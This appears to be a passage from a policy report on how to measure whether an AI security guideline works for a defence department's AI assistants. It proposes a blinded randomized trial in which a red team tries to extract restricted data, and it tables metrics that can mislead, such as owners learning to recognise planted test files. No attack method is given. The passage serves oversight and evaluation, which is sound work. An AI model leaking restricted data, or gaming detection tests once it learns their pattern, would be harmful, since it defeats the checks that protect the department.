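Agreement between assessors does not prove that the guideline improves security. A department with 40 similar assistants could test whether it does by choosing 20 at random to adopt the guideline first. Suppose a red team then extracts restricted data from 5 of those 20 and from 12 of the other 20. If the guideline had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in 20. The testers should not know which assistants have adopted the guideline, because they may otherwise try harder against one group.

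Other measures are cheaper but easier to misread.

| Measure | Encouraging result | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reported spills | A rise as staff learn to report them, then a fall | Staff may have stopped reporting |
| Planted test spills that the system detects | A rising share | Owners may learn what the test files look like |
| Time to approve a new model | Short and steady | Teams may be skipping tests |
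| Ordinary requests that the assistant blocks | A small share | Staff may have given up asking |
| Exceptions past their end date | None | Officials may keep extending the dates |
| Use of unapproved chatbots | A fall | The network cannot see personal phones |

A single agency may have too few incidents to reveal a trend. A House Armed Services subcommittee's text for the next annual defence act includes a proposed department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, as well as a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

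The Department of War's strategy calls for monthly figures on how quickly GenAI.mil and six other projects deploy AI, along with measures of use and effect on missions. The measures of use and effect will largely decide which systems get future funding. A team that delays a release to fix a security fault could score worse on all these measures than a team that ignores the fault. The monthly report should therefore also include red-team results and overdue exceptions, and funding decisions should take them into account.
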